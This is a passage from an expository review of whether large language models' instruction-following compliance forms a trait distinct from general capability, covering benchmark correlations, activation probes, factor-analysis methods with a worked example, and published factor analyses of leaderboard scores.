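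The published scores allow a rough check of whether compliance is a single trait. The constraints fall into five categories: formatting, lexical (word choice), syntactic (sentence structure), semantic (meaning and tone) and business or legal. Across the seven models, the ten pairwise correlations between category scores range from −0.27 to 0.75 and average 0.32. With so few models, none of the ten is statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a modest common trait or no common trait.

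The highest correlation, 0.75, is between the semantic and business categories. GPT-4o-mini judged only these two categories, so its biases as a judge may have contributed to the correlation.

Compliance on MOSAIC doesn't closely follow general capability. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 93.0% over the five categories, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B averaged 93.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 90.7%. Compliance may be a separate trait, or the score may depend heavily on a few quirks, such as which symbol a model tends to use for lists.

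Comparing scores on whole tests is another way to look for a common trait. Pyatkin and colleagues report IFEval and IFBench scores for six small models that they had trained to meet constraints. Across the six, the two scores correlate at only about 0.3. The model with the highest IFEval score, 92.2%, tied for the lowest IFBench score, 44.6%. These models are unusual because their training included IFEval's own constraints, and six is a very small sample. Still, scores on two tests of the same ability with such similar designs ought to correlate more strongly.

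Some of their training experiments also suggest that models learn rather narrow skills. When they trained a model on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on another, such as 1 to 20, it consistently did worse than a model trained on the test range. But leaving all constraints about capital letters or all constraints about format out of training barely reduced the IFEval score. Either what the model learned from the other constraints carried over, or it could already meet the missing ones.

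### Position and number

If a model meets a constraint at one position in a list and breaks the same constraint at another, the constraint's difficulty alone can't be the reason. Purpura and colleagues found that the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models complied more with constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude complied more with later ones. Distyl AI gave 20 models growing lists of keywords to include in a business report and also found a bias towards earlier instructions.

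The preference for early constraints in MOSAIC is partly an artefact of list length. Every list has a first position, but only the longest have a twentieth. If longer lists reduce compliance at every position, early positions will show higher compliance even when position makes no difference. The preference for later constraints is more convincing because it appears despite this bias.

In MOSAIC, nearly all the models did worse when prompts had more than 15 constraints. Multiplying probabilities, as described above, can't explain this, because the prompt score is the average share of constraints met. The models must have become worse at following individual constraints.

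Conflicts between constraints could be one reason. For example, one constraint requires a special marker at the beginning of the text and another requires the reply to be in JSON, but a reply that opens with the marker isn't valid JSON. A model can satisfy both by putting the marker inside the JSON. Qwen3 tended to fail one of these constraints when it met the other (a correlation of −0.53). In Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correlation was 0.63, so the conflict seems to be avoidable. A long list of constraints contains more such pairs, and handling them takes planning as well as compliance.

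### Looking for compliance inside the model

Researchers have also looked inside models for a common signal of compliance. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict something from those numbers.

To build a probe for compliance, researchers record a model's activations for many prompts and label each case as a success or a failure. A linear probe then learns a weight for each activation value, and a high weighted sum predicts success. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain information about compliance, although the model may not use that information.

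*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with up to 13 billion parameters on five types of constraint from IFEval, such as including or avoiding certain keywords. It combined each type with the same 100 tasks so that a probe couldn't use differences between tasks to tell the constraints apart.

A probe's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes trained on 70 of the tasks and tested on the other 30, using activations from the end of the prompt, had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.88. So before a model had written anything, the probes could predict whether it would comply.

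The probes failed on new types of constraint. When Heo and colleagues trained on four types and tested on the fifth, the average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.56. They repeated this with 25 types, in case four were too few to learn from, and got similar results.

These results may arise because the probes merely learned to recognise types of constraint. If a model nearly always meets one type and often fails another, such a probe would predict compliance quite well on new tasks but fail on a type it had never seen. Phi-3, the model with the AUC of 0.88, met one of the five types 100% of the time. If Heo and colleagues trained each probe on all the types together, as their description suggests, recognising the type could account for part of the probe's success on Phi-3.

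They also changed the models' behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations. This raised the share of successful replies by two to six percentage points, depending on the model, while adding random directions lowered it. This is better evidence that the direction matters, but the effect is small. They had also trained the probe on the same prompts they used for this test, although the results were only slightly worse when they used separate prompts.

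To find out what the direction represents, the researchers reworded prompts, made the instruction easier and chose more familiar tasks. Rewording moved the activations along the direction the most. If rewording a prompt can turn a failure into a success, the model already had the ability. This part of the study used only 20 prompts about forbidden keywords and two Llama models.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a universal signal in three models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their nine tasks ranged from writing a certain number of words to keeping a positive sentiment or a formal style. For each model, they trained a specialist probe for every task and one general probe on all the tasks.

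The general probe was less accurate on average than the specialist probes. It scored 68% against their 75% in Gemma, 72% against 76% in Llama, and 63% against 71% in Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. If models had a universal signal for meeting a constraint, the general probe should have done about as well as the specialists. The specialists mostly did poorly on each other's tasks, with some exceptions such as the Llama probe for topic, which was between 78% and 87% accurate on sentiment and on avoiding a word.

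They then edited the activations to remove the directions that one probe relied on, and retested the other probes. Only a few pairs of tasks depended on each other. Removing the general probe's directions had little effect on most of the specialist probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating many separate skills rather than through a universal mechanism.

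They present this as a challenge to the "instruction-following dimension" of Heo and colleagues, but the two studies largely agree about how general the signal is, since Heo and colleagues found no direction that worked for new types of constraint.

The studies' results seem to conflict on when compliance becomes predictable. In the first, probes could predict it from the end of the prompt, but in the second they did no better than guessing until the reply had begun. Rocchetti and Ferrara take this as evidence that models monitor constraints while writing instead of planning ahead.

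The difference comes from the source of the replies. Heo and colleagues used replies that each model wrote itself. Rocchetti and Ferrara used a fixed collection of texts from several models and existing datasets. To create an example of noncompliance, they paired a prompt with a correct reply to a different prompt, such as a request for five words with a 20-word sentence. Activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point, so at the end of the prompt they can't contain information about which reply the researchers will add, and the probes had to fail there whether or not models plan ahead.

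The same choice limits what we can conclude from the study about compliance. Its probes detect whether a text meets a constraint, which is closer to recognising a correct answer than to a tendency to give one. Recognising a formal style and counting characters are different skills, so one signal is unlikely to cover both. A model could still have a general tendency to follow instructions that relies on many separate skills.

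Models could differ in overall compliance even if they have no universal mechanism for it. Suppose one developer trains its models on many kinds of constraint and another on only a few. The first developer's models would probably do better on nearly every kind, so researchers comparing the two groups would find a compliance factor, even if each kind of constraint relied on a separate part of the model.

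## How factor analysis could detect a compliance dimension

Factor analysis is the standard way to look for a compliance factor. It starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and it only works if the table contains the right benchmarks and models.

### The common factor model

Researchers first standardise each column, so that every test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the language models. The common factor model then splits each score into parts. A language model's score on test j is

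zⱼ = ℓⱼ₁f₁ + ℓⱼ₂f₂ + … + uⱼ

Each f is the language model's level on one latent factor, and this level is the same for every test. Each ℓ is a loading, the strength of the link between that factor and the test, and it is the same for every language model. The last term, u, is the unique part, which no other test shares.

In the simplest version, the factors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and don't correlate with each other. The unique parts don't correlate with the factors or with each other. To find the correlation between tests i and j, multiply their two equations together and average over all the language models. Any product of two different factors averages to zero, as does any product involving a unique part, while each f² averages to 1. That leaves

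rᵢⱼ = ℓᵢ₁ℓⱼ₁ + ℓᵢ₂ℓⱼ₂ + …

The same calculation for a single test gives its variance, which is 1:

1 = ℓⱼ₁² + ℓⱼ₂² + … + ψⱼ

A test's communality is the sum of its squared loadings, the share of its variance that the common factors explain. The remainder, ψ, is its uniqueness, which includes random noise and any real ability or habit that only this test measures.

Both equations can be written as one, R = LL′ + Ψ. R is the table of correlations, L is the table of loadings, L′ is L with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ has the uniquenesses on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this factor model to a table of 60 language models and 44 benchmarks.

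Researchers know only R and must estimate L and Ψ from it. A common method, principal axis factoring, starts with a guess at each communality and finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. Those loadings imply new communalities, and the program repeats these steps until the communalities barely change.

### A worked example

Suppose every reasoning test loads only on a general factor, at 0.8, and every compliance test loads 0.5 on the general factor and 0.6 on a compliance factor. A reasoning test then has a communality of 0.64 and a uniqueness of 0.36. A compliance test has a communality of 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 and a uniqueness of 0.39.

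| Pair of tests | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two reasoning tests | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Two compliance tests | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.61 |
| One of each | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |

The second factor isn't obvious at a glance, because all the correlations are positive and compliance tests correlate with each other slightly less than reasoning tests do. A researcher can detect it by testing whether a single factor explains the correlations. The reasoning tests correlate with each other at 0.64, which implies that they load 0.8 on a single factor. They correlate with the compliance tests at 0.40, which implies that the compliance tests load 0.5. Two compliance tests should therefore correlate at only 0.25, but they correlate at 0.61. The compliance factor accounts for the remaining 0.36.

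No set of loadings on one factor fits all three correlations. Raising the compliance loading to 0.78 would reproduce the 0.61 correlation between compliance tests, but compliance and reasoning tests would then have to correlate at 0.62 instead of 0.40.

### Choosing the number of factors

Many benchmark studies instead use principal component analysis, which produces components like those in Plisiecki and colleagues' study of questionnaires. It looks similar to factor analysis but has no unique part. Kearns points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this amounts to assuming no test has variance of its own, such as errors caused by an unusual answer format.

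The assumption makes the main dimension look stronger than it is, especially when there are few tests. Four reasoning tests from the example share 64% of their variance, but their first principal component accounts for 73% because it also includes some of each test's unique variance.

A component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures, in units of one test's variance. With four reasoning tests and four compliance tests, the example has eigenvalues of 4.48 and 1.27, followed by six between 0.36 and 0.39. The researcher has to decide whether the component with eigenvalue 1.27 reflects a real second dimension or an accident of which language models are in the sample. *Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of survey data, calls choosing the number of factors the most important decision in the procedure.

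Kaiser's popular rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but random scores also produce eigenvalues above 1. In a table of random scores with 60 rows and 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue is typically above 3. Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors for their table of that size using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, so chance may have contributed to some of the smaller factors.

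Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real one, averages their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than the corresponding random average. For eight tests and 100 language models, the second random average is about 1.3, so parallel analysis could easily miss the compliance factor in the example. For 1,000 language models, it is about 1.1, and parallel analysis would usually detect the factor.

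*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* applied parallel analysis to 156 models and ten benchmarks and retained only one factor. This is good evidence of a strong general factor, but the method could miss a second factor of moderate size in a sample like this, particularly if few of the benchmarks measure it.

### Why the axes are arbitrary

Knowing the number of factors does not settle what they are. With two factors, each test can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two loadings. The correlations depend only on the points' distances from the origin and the angles between them, so rotating the axes changes every loading but none of the correlations.

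Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023) give the general proof in *When it counts*. Multiplying L by any rotation P gives new loadings LP. Because PP′ is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of 1), (LP)(LP)′ = LPP′L′ = LL′, the same result as with the old loadings.

The worked example has at least three natural descriptions:

| Position of the axes | Reasoning tests load | Compliance tests load |
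|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.60 |
| First axis through the compliance tests | 0.51 and 0.61 | 0.78 and 0 |
| Varimax rotation | 0.75 and 0.27 | 0.27 and 0.73 |

In the middle row, the compliance tests measure only the general factor, while the reasoning tests also measure a factor specific to them. Varimax, a rotation that pushes loadings to be either large or near zero, removes the general factor and leaves one factor for each kind of test. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses varimax to find behavioural dimensions in AI agents, so a general factor could be hard to see in its loadings even if there is one.

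All three descriptions fit the data equally well, so factor analysis can't show that one dimension is capability and the other is compliance. It can show that the scores have two dimensions, since rotation never changes that number. To identify the dimensions, researchers need outside evidence, such as a training change that moves models along one axis and not the other.

### Why one compliance test is not enough

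If we remove all the compliance tests except one, the remaining test correlates at 0.40 with every reasoning test. Its true loadings are still 0.5 on the general factor and 0.6 on the compliance factor, with a uniqueness of 0.39. But a factor model with no compliance factor, in which the test has a loading of 0.5 on the general factor and a uniqueness of 0.75, would produce exactly the same correlation table.

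The compliance loading doesn't affect the correlations because no other test loads on that factor. It only affects the test's own variance, where 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.39 and 0.25 + 0.75 both equal 1, so any compliance loading from 0 to about 0.87 fits equally well. Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes call a factor with only one non-zero loading a "spurious factor" in *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown* (2023). They show that moving it into the uniqueness leaves the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, unchanged. Adding more language models or reasoning tests to the table therefore doesn't help.

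Repeating the test could rule out noise as the explanation for a uniqueness of 0.75. If a second run gave nearly the same scores, the test must measure something besides general capability, but that could be a tendency to follow instructions or something much narrower, such as skill at counting words.

With two compliance tests, the researcher can see that they share something beyond the general factor, but can't tell how much compliance each test measures. Their correlation is 0.61, and the general factor explains 0.25 of it. The remaining 0.36 is the product of their compliance loadings, which could be 0.6 × 0.6 or 0.45 × 0.8. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues explain that a factor needs at least three tests that load on it. Their counting rule also requires at least five tests for any pair of factors. Three compliance tests and two reasoning tests would be just enough in principle, though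 with noisy data a researcher would want more.

Factor analysis can also treat the individual prompts within a benchmark as separate tests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) did this with six benchmarks, including IFEval, and more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It used a bifactor model, in which each prompt loads on a general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark.

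A factor extracted from IFEval alone reflects everything that its prompts have in common. That could include the effects of developers training models on its 25 types of constraint, as well as a general tendency to comply. To tell these apart, researchers would need to add prompts from other compliance tests and check whether they load on the same factor.

### How the choice of models changes the result

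Suppose half the models in a sample are base models and half are instruction-tuned. Scores on different compliance tests are uncorrelated within each half, but the tuned models score two within-half standard deviations higher on every test. In the combined sample, any two compliance tests will correlate at 0.5.

Factor analysis would find a compliance factor in this sample of base and tuned models. The factor would reflect a real effect of training, but it would not show whether some tuned models are generally more compliant than others. Mixing the two kinds of model can also hide compliance. If base models lose marks on reasoning tests because they don't answer in the required format, the gap between base and tuned models raises the correlations among all the tests, and compliance looks like part of general capability.

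The mixture clearly matters on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the model characteristic with by far the largest effect on the IFEval factor was a label for instruction tuning and the use of a chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user.

Near-duplicate models cause a different problem. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions, merges (combinations of several models' parameters) or compressed copies of a few originals. *LLM DNA* (2025) compared the behaviour of 305 models and found that members of a family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, consistently grouped together. A thousand entries derived from 50 originals contain much less information than a thousand independent models. Parallel analysis would set the threshold for the second eigenvalue in the worked example at about 1.1, but the right threshold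 may be closer to the 1.4 for 50 models, so a quirk of one popular family could be mistaken for a factor.

Researchers can remove duplicate models before the analysis. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac used clustering and their own judgement to cut 3,862 leaderboard models to 591. Hardy and colleagues instead kept the duplicates and added a term for who contributed each model.

The range of models studied can make compliance look more or less important than it would across the full population. If a researcher studies only leading models, whose general capability varies half as much as in the full population, the correlation between reasoning tests in the worked example drops from 0.64 to 0.31. Reasoning and compliance tests correlate at 0.15, while compliance tests still correlate with each other at 0.52. Compliance now looks like the main dimension, even though the tests are the same.

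If the models instead vary half as much in compliance, perhaps because every developer uses similar instruction tuning, compliance tests correlate at 0.47 both with each other and with reasoning tests. With four tests of each kind, the second eigenvalue is 0.77. Neither Kaiser's rule nor parallel analysis would keep the second factor, no matter how many models the sample contained.

Ceiling effects narrow the range of scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats a benchmark as saturated when leading models score above 90%, because the scores then vary too little to be useful for factor analysis. On IFEval's 541 prompts, a model with a true success rate of 95% will typically score about one percentage point too high or too low by chance. If the true rates of leading models also vary by about one point, roughly half the variation in their scores is noise. Factor analysis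 of these models could easily miss a compliance factor while still finding a clear general factor in harder reasoning tests.

### Model size as a common cause

Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so size alone could make scores correlate even if the tests required no specific ability in common. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The tests were 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

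For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual scores and correlated the residuals between subtasks. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis supported five factors before the adjustment and six after it.

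The fall is about what the common factor model would predict if size explained roughly half of the general factor's variance. In one of Kearns's factor analyses, size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. In the worked example, where reasoning tests correlate at 0.64, removing that share of the general factor's variance lowers the correlation to 0.48.

Kearns also proposed a structured capabilities model, which builds size into the factor analysis. In an ordinary factor model, the only causes of the scores are the latent factors and error. In the structured version, each capability depends partly on size:

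capability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

The capabilities then determine the scores through loadings, as before. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped relationship between capability and accuracy. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance shared by the subtasks. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is "a proxy for model scale".

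That conclusion is too strong. Kearns also analysed the transformed scores without the size term, and the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with it, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. An even split is also weak evidence against a general factor, since rotating the factors can produce an even split without changing any correlations. After Kearns subtracted the effect of size, the largest eigenvalue was still 9.34 out of 19, or 49% of the variance.

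The statistical evidence for including the size term is mixed. Adding it improved the Akaike information criterion, but all four measures of absolute fit that Kearns reports for the transformed scores became worse, although the comparative fit index worsened only slightly. One likely reason for the worse fit is that the structured model lets size affect a subtask only through the five capabilities. Kearns also used the structured model to predict scores on subtasks left out of the analysis. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

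Kearns's study can't show whether compliance is separable from capability, because none of the 19 subtasks tests compliance. All the questions were multiple choice, and the scoring program counted whichever option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model could not lose marks by answering in the wrong format.

Adjusting for model size could still help reveal a compliance factor. If size explains 47% of the general factor in the worked example and has no effect on compliance, removing it lowers the correlation between reasoning and compliance tests from 0.40 to 0.27, while compliance tests still correlate with each other at 0.56. If larger models are also more compliant for some other reason, the adjustment would remove part of the compliance factor too.

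Adjusting for size also removes real differences in capability, since extra parameters help make models more capable. The result applies only to models of equal size, so it doesn't settle whether compliance and capability differ across all models. Researchers can make this adjustment mainly for open models because, as Maimon and colleagues note, the sizes of proprietary ones are largely undisclosed.

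Release date is another possible common cause, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component explained 77%. Release date therefore accounts for some of the correlation between benchmarks, but most of it remains.

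## What factor analyses of benchmarks have found

Most factor analyses of benchmark scores find a strong general factor. Three research groups also report a dimension they call instruction following. Two of them derive it from a single compliance test, IFEval, and the third derives it from tests that don't measure compliance.

### Early analyses without a compliance test

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text). Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance.

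The estimates are uncertain because there were so few models. The comparative fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way.

None of the 27 tasks Burnell and colleagues analysed tested compliance, so no compliance factor could appear. But they did correlate each factor with whether a model was instruction-tuned. The correlation was 0.44 for reasoning, 0.23 for comprehension and −0.50 for language modelling. Tuned models did better on the reasoning tasks and worse at predicting ordinary text, so instruction tuning doesn't simply raise every score. Only eight of the 29 models were tuned, though, and five of those came from one OpenAI series, so the correlations may partly reflect how that series differed from the rest.

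Other early work used the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics and truthfulness. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) reviews two of these studies. In 2023, Ilić extracted a general factor from the leaderboard and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and found that it correlated positively with model size. Kipnis and colleagues estimated each model's skill on each of the six benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 80% of the variation in those estimates. Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study of leaderboard models also found a common factor.

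These studies are good evidence that models that score well on one test of ability tend to score well on others. They don't show whether those models also score well on compliance, because the leaderboard had no instruction-following test until its second version.

### One factor, with IFBench in the data

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including IFBench, which tests instruction compliance. It kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

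| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading on the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.94 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.87 |
| IFBench | Following constraints | 0.86 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work in a command line | 0.83 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.77 |

IFBench had the sixth-highest loading on the general factor among the ten benchmarks, at 0.861. The factor therefore leaves 26% of the variance in IFBench scores unexplained (1 − 0.861²), close to the average of 25% for all ten. It predicts IFBench scores about as well as it predicts scores in competition mathematics. If compliance were largely independent of capability, IFBench should have had a much lower loading than the other benchmarks.

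A test doesn't necessarily load highly on the general factor. The same researchers gave ten models a set of visual puzzles, and the puzzle scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models is a very small sample, so this result is only suggestive.

This result is weaker evidence about compliance than it looks, because IFBench also tests skills such as counting. The loading shows only that IFBench scores track capability, and compliance itself might track it less closely.

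Compliance could also account for much of the unexplained 26% of the variance. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a model with a true success rate of 50% will typically score about three points too high or too low. If the standard deviation of scores across models were 15 points, that noise would account for only 4% of the variance. The other 22% would be something IFBench measures reliably but the general factor doesn't explain. If all of that were compliance, IFBench would have a loading of 0.47 on a compliance factor, but the 22% could just as well be skill at counting words.

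### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a larger set of scores with more gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into an overall capability index. For this analysis, it kept only the benchmarks created since 2023 and the models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most.

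The second component was only about as large as one from random data. It had positive weights on tests of AI agents, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights on some video, image and advanced mathematics tests. It got its nickname because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

None of the benchmarks weighted heavily in the "Claudiness" component tests compliance. The component could still reflect compliance, since agents have to stick to a task over many steps, but Epoch AI has a simpler explanation, that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding. A component can reflect one company's priorities instead of a trait that varies among models in general.

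The missing scores would also make a compliance component hard to detect. When a model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch AI estimated one from the five most similar models. Such an estimate depends on the model's other scores, so it can't show that the model is unusually good or bad at that benchmark.

Epoch AI has separately published correlations between benchmarks, based on how each benchmark ranks models rather than on their exact scores. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, with none for instruction compliance.

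Some of these pairs had only five models in common, few enough that two unrelated tests would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

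IFBench may load highly because following instructions draws on the same ability as science and mathematics, or because the companies that can afford to make a model good at mathematics also pay for better instruction tuning. In the latter case, developers could change compliance and capability separately, even though their released models show little sign of it. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Claude's strength as an agent did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics.

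### An instruction-following skill in Sloth

Sloth is a method for predicting a large model's performance from the scores of smaller models in the same family. Maia Polo and colleagues applied it to the 12 benchmarks in the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only one of these, IFEval, tests instruction compliance. Their data covered 30 model families, 15 of which had scores on both versions.

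The method assumes that a few latent skills determine all 12 scores. Each skill depends on the model's size and the amount of text in its training:

skill = family constant + a × log(parameters) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

Each skill has its own values of a, b and c, which are the same for every family. The family constant accounts for everything else, such as data quality. The score on each benchmark is a weighted sum of the skills passed through an S-shaped curve, and the weights work like factor loadings. Base and instruction-tuned versions count as separate families, so their constants can differ.

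Maia Polo and colleagues got the best predictions with three skills. After rotation, they named one "reasoning", which had high loadings for tests of mathematics, science and logic, and another "knowledge", which had high loadings for three tests of common sense and basic facts. They named the third "instruction following", and it was dominated by IFEval.

In a comparison of base models with their tuned versions, tuning strongly raised the instruction-following skill in every model family plotted, and by much more than differences in size and training data did. Its effect on knowledge was mixed, and reasoning rose in some families and fell in others.

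The third skill is not much more than the IFEval score, so the comparison mainly shows that instruction tuning raises IFEval scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks that training can affect compliance separately from capability, because it can't show whether the tuned models also became better at following instructions that IFEval doesn't test.

Whether instruction following appears as a separate skill also depends on how many skills the analysis includes. With two, it blends into the others and the effect of tuning is no longer visible. With four, the skills again can no longer be interpreted clearly.

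This is unsurprising given how Sloth works. An ordinary factor model gives each test a unique part for variation it doesn't share with the others, but Sloth does not. If IFEval behaves unlike the other 11 benchmarks for any reason, Sloth therefore fits its scores best by giving it a skill of its own. IFEval is bound to behave somewhat differently because the data mix base and tuned models, and tuning changes IFEval scores far more than scores on most other benchmarks.

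Maia Polo and colleagues also used the three skills to predict performance on tasks outside the leaderboard. Reasoning was by far the most important skill for completing code, while performance on a test of emotional intelligence depended on both reasoning and knowledge. Instruction following was not among the main predictors of either. In people, by contrast, conscientiousness helps predict both school grades and job performance. Two tasks are too few to rule out a similar role for instruction following, but the result does not support the idea that it is a broad trait.

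Several of the researchers behind Sloth also worked on *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same 12 benchmarks. It addresses the instability by choosing "anchor" benchmarks for each skill in advance, which are assumed to depend on that skill alone. This fixes what each skill means, so the axes can no longer be rotated.

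Researchers choose the anchors based on knowledge of the field or earlier exploratory analyses such as Sloth. Of these 12 benchmarks, only IFEval could plausibly anchor an instruction-following skill. The researchers therefore built the skill into the analysis, so its appearance in the results is not independent support for Sloth.

### A causal order among capabilities

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) investigated whether some capabilities affect others. They used over 1,500 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It has six benchmarks, and IFEval is again the only one that tests compliance.

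The main analysis covers models that developers had fine-tuned from four bases: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. Models built on the same base share the same pre-training, so comparing them removes one of the main reasons that benchmark scores rise and fall together.

For each base model, the researchers first looked for components, which are combinations of benchmark scores that vary independently of one another. They then searched for three latent factors that could produce the scores in all four groups. The first factor may affect the second and third, and the second may affect the third, but never the reverse. The relationship between factors and benchmarks must be the same in every group, while the strength of the factors' effects on one another can differ. The program tried every way of matching up the components and kept the one that best fit these requirements.

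The first factor corresponded to two tests of general reasoning and knowledge, BBH and MMLU-Pro, the second to IFEval, and the third almost exactly to a set of hard mathematics problems. Jin and colleagues conclude that general ability affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematical ability.

Their equation for models based on Llama-3-8B shows how much of the second factor is independent of the first:

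z₂ = 2.76 × z₁ + 24 × ε₂

Here z₁ is general ability, z₂ is instruction following, and ε₂ is an independent influence with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of z₁ is 5.69, so general ability contributes 2.76 × 5.69, or 15.7, to the standard deviation of z₂, compared with 24 from the independent influence. Variance depends on the squares of these contributions, so general ability explains 30% of the variance in z₂. For the other three bases, it explains between 14% and 38%. Among models with the same base, then, most of the variation in the instruction-following factor is independent of general ability.

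That is the strongest evidence for separability in any of these analyses, but it has several weaknesses. One is that the second factor reflects mathematics as well as instruction following. The formula that computes it from the benchmarks gives IFEval a weight of 0.93 and the hard mathematics test 0.77. Some of the apparent effect of instruction following on mathematics may come from this overlap.

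The first factor also depends on which base models are included. When Jin and colleagues added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, it stopped representing general ability and became a trade-off between BBH and MMLU-Pro on one side and IFEval and mathematics on the other. The second and third factors stayed much the same. The two added groups had only 65 and 94 models, but Jin and colleagues accept that the causal graph can be sensitive to which base models they include.

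The link from general ability to instruction following also depends on which models are included. Some fine-tuned models on the leaderboard perform worse on average than their base models. When the researchers removed these, the link's weight fell from 2.76 to 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and from 1.70 to −0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B.

The causal order deserves some scepticism because the method looks for an order in any set of benchmarks it is given. When Jin and colleagues applied it to three mathematics exams, they got an order they call counterintuitive, in which elementary and high-school mathematics depend on college mathematics.

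### Fine-tuning on IFEval

Jin and colleagues also tested their graph by experiment. They fine-tuned four base models on data from IFEval and measured the models' scores on all six benchmarks before and after. If instruction following affects mathematical performance, the mathematics scores should rise too.

| Base model | IFEval | Hard mathematics | Largest change on the other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
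| Llama-3-8B | 12% to 50% | 5% to 5% | Up 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% to 50% | 23% to 28% | 1 point |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% to 55% | 29% to 32% | Down 4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% to 63% | 13% to 12% | Down 3 points |

IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points, while most other scores barely changed. This is more direct evidence of a separate training effect than Sloth's comparison, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result.

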